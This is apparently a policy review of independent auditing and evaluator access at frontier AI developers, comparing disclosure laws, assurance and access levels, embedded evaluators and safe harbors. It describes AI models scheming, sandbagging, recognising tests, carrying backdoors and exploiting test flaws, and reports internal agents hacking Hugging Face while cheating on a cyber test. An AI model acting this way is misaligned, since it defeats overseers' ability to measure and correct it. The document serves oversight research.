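- Robustness assessment applies the outsider's own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards.
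- Supplementation brings in skills or staff that the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who design a new test for it.

The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or beyond one might need independent tests as well. It would give assessors only the information they need. However, the report describes what member companies do or have considered doing, and explicitly excludes assessments of regulatory compliance. It supports the claim that internal teams have valuable knowledge, but it does not show that the law should let those teams make every decision about access.

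The same report also contains good evidence for the other side. The Frontier Model Forum says that when outsiders repeat a developer's tests, they often find subtle but important problems, such as programming errors, biased scoring, or results that change with small differences in wording. Reviewers of a company's safety reasoning may find that the company ignored contrary results or treated a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. Staff who know their model very well can still make all of these mistakes, and some may be harder to see after months of working on the model.

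An evaluator with extended access could also interview staff and learn much of what they know. Letting developers decide whether to grant that access is justified only if outsiders rarely find anything important, or if companies will invite them in whenever there might be something to find. The second assumption is hard to defend, because a company that has overlooked a problem has no particular reason to ask for help with it.

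### Tests that are too immature for a statute

In 2025, Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. A legislature might require a quiz on pathogens that, when the law is written, separates dangerous models from safe ones. Two years later, every new model might get full marks, and officials could no longer use the quiz to identify the dangerous ones. Companies would still have to run it, leaving their biosecurity staff less time to develop a better test.

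Evaluation researchers also have serious doubts about their methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the settings in which a model was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and results get less accurate as systems become more complex. Another worry is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that without technical standards, evaluators design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

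I think this is the best argument against writing particular tests into law. It is much weaker against a law that gives evaluators access and lets them choose the tests.

Developers' own reports also depend on these immature methods, so under a disclosure law, the public relies on the same science without an independent check on how the company applied it.

Some weaknesses in current evaluations come from evaluators' poor working conditions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It narrowed the work to fit that schedule and then got only four business days, although at least 20 are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms and that legal mandates could change this.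 A law could set a minimum evaluation period without specifying which tests to run.

Ruling out that kind of law too would require showing that outside tests add almost nothing even under good conditions. Mallen doesn't claim this, though he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

### Box-ticking and false assurance

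A mandate could also make people less careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that in 2023 and 2024, when the risks were less clear, early legislation might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the most important dangers. He adds in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. A company might then focus on passing the audit, and the public might assume that a model that passed was safe.

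Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a required audit catches 30 of them and never fails a safe one. Of the 970 models that pass, 70 are dangerous, so a model that passes still has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the audit. That is a small improvement, but if customers and officials drop their other precautions because a model passed, they could end up worse off than with no audit.

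Audits can also be required before the things they depend on are in place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law lists obligations, such as severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, without stating the prerequisites they rest on. The paper aims to make the framework work, so its criticism is more a case for putting the steps in the right order than a case against audits.

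A developer's favourable report on itself can create false assurance too. This argument favours disclosure alone only if a weak audit reassures people so much more than a company's own claim that the added complacency outweighs the value of whatever the audit caught. This could happen, since an official pass carries more authority, but Amodei offers no evidence that it does. Legislators could also reduce the danger by requiring auditors to publish their reasoning and the limits of their work instead of a simple pass.

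### A short list now and more later

A modest law is more likely to pass. When Anthropic made its 2025 proposal, it could point out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had safety frameworks much like its own. Putting the practice into law would require little change from these companies and stop them from withdrawing their disclosures later. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

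The record in US states gives this argument some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But Illinois enacted its audit requirement on 6 July 2026, so legislators may now be able to pass stronger laws than they could when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A minimal baseline is the better choice if the realistic alternative is no law, but it is harder to defend if a stronger law could pass or if a weak federal law would override stronger state ones.

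Supporters also argue that legislators can add deeper checks later. In 2025, when people disagreed about whether and when AI could pose catastrophic risks, Anthropic presented disclosure as a way to gather evidence. If published results and incident reports revealed a serious danger, legislators could write rules for that danger rather than guess at it in advance. The Accord also leaves room to add deeper checks later.

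This plan depends on the evidence appearing and legislators acting on it before the harm occurs. Under a disclosure law, much of the evidence comes from the companies the new rules would restrict. Legislation is also slow. Amodei warns that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years Congress can take to act, and Illinois's first audit duties begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. Waiting is reasonable if clear warning signs are likely to appear early, but much riskier if a dangerous ability could appear suddenly in a new model.

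### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic once held this view but later changed its mind. Its July 2025 proposal relied on published frameworks, self-certification and penalties for lying, and did not require outside evaluation. In its letter on SB 53 that September, it praised the bill for putting "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". In December, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic said it had endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill let developers keep their flexibility in how to carry out safety measures.

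By June 2026, Anthropic wanted considerably more than transparency. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI is advancing so quickly. The company's main example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which it says found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei argues that disclosure was the right policy while it was unclear what form the risks would take, and that the risks have now arrived. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers.

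Anthropic's (2026) detailed proposal would require each large developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and could question the company. It would then publish a review, including whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. The company generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information.

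Anthropic still concedes one of the main premises of the case for disclosure, that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but it rejects the conclusion. Its proposal partly avoids the problem of outdated tests, because the evaluator would give a reasoned opinion on a developer's risk assessment instead of applying a test fixed by law. Anthropic also suggests that governments could begin with lighter enforcement and strengthen it as the evaluation field matures.

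A draft bill reported in October would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

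Anthropic may also have commercial reasons for wanting stricter rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Those suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show that Anthropic's argument is wrong. A supporter of disclosure could count the change as a success, because a developer published evidence of a new danger and then called for stronger rules. But Anthropic volunteered both the evidence and the proposal, and other companies may judge the same risks differently. AP reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have played down concerns about runaway AI and stressed that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products.

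## The case for extended access at every frontier developer

Under a disclosure law, outsiders judge a company mainly by what it publishes. Supporters of extended access think this is not enough even when the company is honest, because some of the most important details are legitimately secret and others make sense only to experts. They want independent specialists to examine that material and report what others can safely conclude from it. The argument originally applied to models, and later writers extended it to the companies that build them.

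### The 2024 paper on black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Casper and colleagues released in January 2024, is the fullest early statement of the argument. At the time, outside evaluators tested the leading private models only by voluntary arrangement and, as far as the public knew, mostly through black-box access. Academics had done most of their earlier work on models whose weights, data and methods were open, so the most powerful systems got shallower scrutiny than weaker ones. Google lobbied against deeper access in 2021, telling EU legislators that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

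Proponents of extended access argue first that black-box testers can try so few of the possible prompts that the result depends heavily on what they think to ask. They can easily miss a backdoor, which makes an otherwise normal model misbehave when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, such as a certain phrase. A developer who knows the questions in advance can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

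White-box access makes the search for weaknesses in a model's safeguards more efficient. Evaluators can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. Suppose an evaluator is looking for a prompt that gets a model to discuss a pathogen it normally refuses to discuss. With black-box access, they change a word, see whether the refusal weakens, and try again. With gradients, a program can estimate the effect of thousands of word changes at once and test the most promising ones. Evaluators can also attack the model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt. Readers have better reason to trust safeguards that survive these stronger attacks than safeguards that have survived only handwritten prompts.

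Outside-the-box access helps evaluators decide where to look and work out what caused a problem. The training data may show that the model had already seen the test questions, which would make its score misleading. Internal reports may show that the company's own testers broke the safeguards with role-play, so outsiders can start there instead of spending their first week discovering it. One way Casper and colleagues suggest addressing the risk of leaks is to give evaluators a connection through which they can run any test they like on a model but can't copy its weights. They call this "de facto white-box access".

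The paper concludes that people who want more scrutiny should give auditors more access, but it doesn't follow that every model needs the deepest inspection. The paper shows which tests each kind of access makes possible, but not how often those tests would change an auditor's verdict. Still, it makes it hard for a company to argue that a clean black-box result should settle doubts about its model.

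### From the model to the company

Even a perfect test of one model can give a false picture of the company that built it. In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, call this mistake an abstraction error and describe several ways to make it.

An audit can reach an accurate finding about a company's public chatbot and still miss other ways the company's models could cause harm. Suppose a company claims its model can't meaningfully help anyone develop biological weapons, and an auditor finds that this is true of the public chatbot. The company may also be running a stronger model internally, or supplying one customer with a version that has fewer safeguards. It may relax a filter a week after the audit. The chatbot may refuse a dangerous request but carry it out when other software breaks the request into small, harmless-looking steps. Or the model's weights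 may sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. Hardware matters because if the company can't account for some of its computing power, that power may have been used to train a model the auditor doesn't know about.

The proposal lists more than 40 authors, though not all of them endorse every claim. Some work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models and could gain work and influence if companies had to admit auditors. That is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though not to dismiss the argument. Much of the evidence comes from other industries.

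### Lessons from finance and aviation

Companies already let financial auditors read highly sensitive records without making them public. These auditors check particular statements as well as internal controls, and they have clear concepts for separating honest error from fraud. Brundage and colleagues would borrow these practices, but they also treat the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors promise much less.

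In aviation, regulators approve designs in advance, companies must report incidents, and some failures can lead to criminal charges. Industry leaders supported the 1926 US law that introduced some certification because they thought aeroplanes could not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. Regulators tightened the rules considerably after disasters such as the 1956 Grand Canyon crash. Brundage and colleagues see the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure. An AI developer that tests its own model and approves its own release is in a similar position.

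These comparisons support the claims that outsiders can examine secret work safely and that self-certification is risky. They are weaker evidence that AI audits would succeed. An aircraft inspector can draw on decades of engineering standards, while an AI auditor may first have to work out what a good test looks like. Access alone is also not enough, since Enron's auditors had access to its books.

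### What evaluators could see by the end of 2025

In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could test models early, and some government institutes had tried deeper access, including to chains of thought and internal documents. Most assessments covered a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them. Relatively few evaluators examined how a company made its safety decisions.

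Even in this limited work, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release, and the developers then fixed them. This is good evidence for outside testing, though not necessarily for the deepest forms of access.

Some evaluators have since been given more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. This kind of access seems practical, since four competing companies gave it to the same outside evaluator.

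### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on its unverified claims. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
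| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, plus output probabilities and chain of thought; safety filters on or off; some internal information | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; internal safety documents; some training data; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
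| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

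At AAL-1, an auditor checking the biological weapons claim would run their own tests for a few weeks, interview key staff and read some internal documents. They could catch a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious mismatch between the company's policy and its paperwork. They might report finding no evidence in three weeks that the model could help build a weapon. They couldn't rule out an ability that only very skilled prompting would reveal, or a second model that the company didn't mention. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions wouldn't count such limited work as an audit.

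At AAL-2, the auditor would rely mainly on evidence they had gathered themselves. They would rerun a sample of the company's pathogen tests, read the records of the release decision and ask staff how it was really made. They would also look for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and check that the model they examined is the one the public is using. These checks could reveal that the company had published only its most favourable results. The auditor might still miss an entire training run that the company had hidden.

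AAL-3 auditors would stay for years and review major decisions as they happened. They should be able to detect most concealment, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be using all its resources to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the idea partly from arms control and suggest that such audits might one day verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

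*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI, defined as systems no more than a year behind the best. The main advantage of AAL-1 is that auditors can already carry out audits at this level. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first examples. AAL-1 would also give evaluators at every frontier developer more access than customers get, because they could test several versions of a model with the filters turned off.

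For the most advanced developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. New abilities tend to appear at these companies first, when people understand the dangers least, so an audit error could do more harm. They leave the exact boundary of this group to later discussion, but suggest it might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best. An audit at this level would probably cost at least as much as California's maximum fine for a violation, and would also take up the company's staff time.

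Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, because much of what those levels require doesn't exist in usable form. An AAL-3 auditor would need a reliable account of all the company's computing power, cryptographic evidence of how it trained each model, and software that raises an alarm when something important changes. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it is running, and auditors would have to take apart sample components to look for tampering. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Companies probably couldn't comply with a law that required either level now.

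### Evaluators inside the company

The incidents of 2026 gave supporters of extended access a new argument. OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that an outsider testing only the finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depended on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors covered every use and how it responded to worrying behaviour.

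Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its point about timing is sound, because tests timed for a September release can't prevent an incident in July.

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, welcomed such promises and set five conditions for making them credible. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want all frontier companies to embed evaluators.

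The letter's first condition is independence. Frontier companies must not own or govern the evaluation organisation or have other significant business with it, and payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. This condition would exclude some plausible candidates. For example, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already had a joint business group.

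The signatories also want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. If a biosecurity team thought a model was dangerous and a cybersecurity team had no concerns, readers should see both opinions, because a single agreed verdict might hide the biosecurity team's warning.

A third condition is that evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without anyone filtering the message. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy or intellectual property. This is considerably stricter than the Illinois law, under which the company itself redacts the audit report. The exception for intellectual property could still cause problems, because the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence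 of a risk.

Evaluators would also need protection from retaliation. The letter asks for safeguards against vindictive lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an embarrassing report. An evaluator whose next contract depended on the company might soften a finding even if nobody asked them to.

Lastly, the letter asks for access equivalent to that of the company's "highly privileged employees". Evaluators would use the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who assess similar risks, and could talk to employees one on one. Customers' sensitive data would stay off limits. This standard is practical because nobody has to write a list of permitted documents and update it every few months. Its weakness is that limits on those employees' access would also apply to evaluators. If the company kept its own safety team from seeing the records of a training run, for example,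 evaluators might not see them either.

METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff and publication without long delays, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Private interviews could matter a great deal, because an engineer may not want to criticise a release decision in front of the manager who made it. Anthropic announced the next day that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

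Some evidence suggests that working inside a company helps auditors. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had discovered several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents after spending three weeks attacking them, which an ordinary customer couldn't have done.

### Protected access for many researchers

Embedding can involve only a few evaluators. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a way to help the much larger number of researchers who test public products. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards. Safety researchers may need to make such attempts, but they could lose their accounts or even be sued for doing so.

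Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings. They would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them.

In 2025, Longpre, Appel and others added proposals for handling flaws once researchers find them: a standard reporting form, company programmes that accept reports about many kinds of flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A prompt that breaks one company's model may well work on another's, so a report that reaches only the first company leaves the others exposed.

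A safe harbor would put little burden on companies and bring in people an embedded team probably wouldn't include. A nurse who speaks Amharic might notice dangerous medical advice in that language that a handful of engineers in San Francisco would never think to test for. But she couldn't find out, as an embedded evaluator could, whether the company had already seen the problem and released the model anyway.

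The open letter treats embedded evaluation as a supplement to wider access for independent researchers. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbors, but only for auditors and researchers who follow established good practice. Some such limit seems necessary, because otherwise anyone caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be doing safety research.

### What the access is for

Critics can reasonably ask why auditors need all this access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access. It also points out that auditors can easily repeat black-box tests and use them on models with very different designs. If auditors could demand anything without giving a reason, they might collect secrets they didn't need, and the company would have no way to tell when the audit was complete.

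Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) answers this by building each assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

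- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would notice.

The access an evaluator needs depends partly on the claim being checked. To check the first, they would have to study training data and records of what the training rewarded. For the third, they would need logs of internal use and information about the monitors. If the monitors covered only 60% of the model's internal work, a report of "no attempts detected" would not cover the other 40%. Apollo agreed in November to assess these four claims at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

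In July METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation of an AI incident should answer, along with the access it might require. According to Tom's Guide, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the model's behaviour.

These proposals largely answer the objection, but they also narrow the demand for access. An evaluator checking a claim about the public chatbot may not need to read board minutes, so a claim-based approach doesn't justify opening everything at every company.

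Still, auditors can't always say in advance what they will need. While checking the published pathogen tests, an auditor might find a log of another test nobody had mentioned, and would have good reason to ask for the results. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediators who could settle disputes over such requests quickly. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

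### Whether an audit can legitimise an unsafe company

An outside evaluator can also make a dangerous company look respectable. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. On this view, calling METR a meaningful check does harm because it could weaken the demand for real oversight.

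METR warns in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early projects with their developers. Confidentiality agreements covered the work, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect the release. Someone who knew only that METR had tested the models could easily have assumed otherwise.

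Deeper access doesn't remove this danger. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He argues that they would find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, and that the rest would be "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would still rather have METR inside Anthropic than not.

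The assurance levels are partly meant to prevent such misunderstandings. An AAL-1 report would state that the auditor took most of the company's statements on trust, and its conclusions would lapse when the system changed significantly. That should help insurers and officials who read the report, but probably not people who see only a headline saying the company passed. Evaluators with full editorial control could at least correct a company that exaggerated their findings. METR had no clear right to do this in its early projects.

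Much of Gyges's criticism applies specifically to voluntary access. If the law required access, a company couldn't remove an evaluator for finding something embarrassing. The evaluator might still be understaffed and too close to people at the company. The company could also release a model that the evaluator considered dangerous, unless the law gave a regulator or a court the power to block the release.

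## The case for access matched to risk and to the question asked

Suppose a developer releases two models. One is an existing chatbot with better Polish spelling, and the other can plan laboratory experiments that its predecessor couldn't. Under a disclosure law, outsiders would barely examine the second model, while a rule requiring access to everything would have auditors reading board minutes about the first. Supporters of an intermediate position want the law to specify what an audit must establish and require the access needed to establish it.

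People who favour extended access partly agree. Brundage and colleagues write that access should depend on the specific audit and be proportional to the risk, but they would still give every auditor black-box access with generous query limits and internal records such as incident reports and decision logs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who decides how much access the risk justifies, and what happens if they get it wrong.

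### Starting from the claim

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an auditor weighs evidence against a specified claim, a scope (the parts of the system the audit covers) and criteria for deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. Access limits which evidence the auditor can collect, but it doesn't make that evidence relevant.

In September, after leading developers had promised to admit outside evaluators, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. An evaluator who has a model's weights but only runs a multiple-choice quiz on pathogens learns how well the model answers quizzes. An evaluator with only an ordinary account would probably learn more about the danger by watching novices attempt harmless laboratory work with the model's help.

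Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Evaluators should decide why they are testing before they choose a test, because the purpose affects every later decision.

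Under such a rule, an auditor would have to justify each request, which protects company secrets, and the company couldn't withhold anything needed to check the claim.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a detailed scheme of three Access Levels (ALs), which combine access to the model, information about it and time. Unlike the AI Assurance Levels, these grade only what an evaluator receives. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

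| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints; a helpful-only version; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the model's standing instructions; statements about internal results; how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
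| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; output probabilities; filter responses | Tool settings; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; custom methods of fine-tuning; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules | More than 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities when the release decision depends on the results |

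Suppose a model fails to plan an experiment with a pathogen. At AL1, an evaluator can read its chain of thought to see whether it refused or lacked the knowledge. At AL2, they can train it on relevant examples and see whether the ability appears. At AL3, they can also look for signs in its activations that it is deliberately underperforming, and read transcripts of the company's own attempts.

Even AL1 would give many evaluators far more time than they have had. Charnock and colleagues describe this level somewhat inconsistently, saying it leaves too little time to rerun tests but also giving it 20 business days.

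More of one kind of access usually can't replace another. A complete list of the training data won't make a backdoor easy to find through black-box queries, and an evaluator with only a week can't read hundreds of internal reports. Output probabilities are one partial exception, since they can make up for some of the time an evaluator lacks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) likewise treats model access, data and computing power as resources that vary together.

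### What "appropriate" could mean in Europe

The EU Code of Practice allows three standards for "appropriate" access: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

AL1 is based on current practice and other parts of the Code. For example, it would give evaluators the same model versions and chain of thought before release that signatories already promise afterwards, on the reasoning that the costs and security risks are probably similar. Under the Code, evaluators are also expected to judge whether safeguards work, so they need to know how those safeguards operate.

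They consider AL2 clearly within reach and point out that companies have already let some outsiders fine-tune models, view output probabilities or study safety filters. AL3 goes further, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

This would give a European evaluator something specific to ask for, but it is the researchers' reading of the Code, and the Commission could read it differently. The researchers also caution that meeting the "best practice" or "state of the art" standard may not be enough to comply. Basing a minimum on accepted practice is also a problem, because the minimum rises only when companies choose to offer more.

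### OpenAI's guidance for evaluators

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI also starts from the claim an evaluation is meant to support. It separates claims about the most a model can do, how well safeguards resist attack, and how models compare. Evaluators should then choose a suitable harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. A fair comparison may need the same harness for every model, while a test of the most a model can do needs the strongest harness a capable user would reasonably use.

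The access evaluators get can change what they conclude. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A low score on the smaller budget would have been poor evidence that the model was harmless. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. Evaluators need computing power to avoid underestimating a model and transcripts to avoid overestimating it, but they don't need its weights for either.

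OpenAI says it gives evaluators reasoning text where they need it to assess deception, sandbagging or a model's awareness that it is being tested. This is an example of matching access to the question in practice.

But a developer that helps set the scope of its own evaluation has an interest in the result. The playbook lists in detail what evaluators should report but sets no minimum period or level of access that OpenAI must provide. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. The institute still found a way past the safeguards that worked across those requests, so OpenAI's influence didn't produce a flattering result. But by choosing the requests, a developer also determines which failures the test can find.

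OpenAI also says the playbook isn't meant to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's tendencies. That leaves out whether a model deceives the people overseeing it, which auditors may need the deepest access to determine.

### Two claims about the same model

Suppose a company claims that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons and doesn't deceive its overseers. An auditor would need different kinds of access to check each claim.

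| | No meaningful help with biological weapons | Does not deceive its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Helpful-only version, filters off, fine-tuning on biology | The exact model in use, earlier checkpoints, raw chain of thought, activations |
| Queries | Thousands of test runs, plus a study with human participants | Tens of thousands of varied tests, plus records of real use |
| Time | About 20 business days for the model tests; probably months for the human study | From training through internal use |
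| Documents | All internal biology results; dual-use material in the training data; safeguard tests | What training rewarded; logs of internal use; coverage of the monitors; incident reports |

The weapons claim concerns the most that somebody could get out of the model, so the auditor removes the model's safeguards and tries to draw out its full ability. Testing three versions of the model on 100 laboratory tasks, with 10 attempts at each task, would take 3,000 runs.

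Those runs would show what the model can do alone, but the claim is about whether it helps people. To test that, the auditor needs a human uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using, say, a search engine. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task with a search engine, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 40% with the model. The auditor would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor would still need those 160 people even with the ability to read the model's activations.

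The deception claim is about what the model tends to do, including when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. A helpful-only or fine-tuned version is less useful for testing this claim, because changing the model may change the tendency. If the auditor sees no deception in 30,000 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that the rate under those conditions is below about 1 in 10,000.

That figure applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. According to OpenAI, when Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, the model still answered correctly, but 52% of the samples contained at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. More tests of the same kind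 wouldn't solve this problem.

For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. Logs of internal use also help because they record what the model did during real work. Neither is conclusive, since researchers may misread activations and logs may not show deception that nobody noticed.

An auditor can get some of this material without unlimited access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites Apollo's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in which Apollo could read internal reasoning text at a limited rate. But a strict limit could make it impossible to run 30,000 tests.

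The two claims also overlap. A model that deliberately fails the biology tests would make the weapons claim look true, so the biology auditor needs a way to check for sandbagging. Access based on a single question can easily be too narrow.

A new evaluator might not be able to settle either claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects newcomers to begin with automated tests, and its guidance on those tests excludes both uplift studies and evaluations of a model's tendencies.

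### Who decides what is proportionate

Charnock and colleagues largely leave the level of access to companies, which can adopt methods that suit their priorities and risk profiles. They say future work should clarify when evaluators need deeper access. Their levels would help a legislator write a rule, but the legislator would still have to decide when each one applies.

That decision is partly circular, because a company that gives AL1 access on the grounds that its model poses little risk has already answered the question it is asking the evaluator to investigate. One solution is to test every new model lightly and give evaluators deeper access when the results are worrying. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence, in which crossing a capability threshold triggers safeguards and further assessment. Outsiders can help at both stages.

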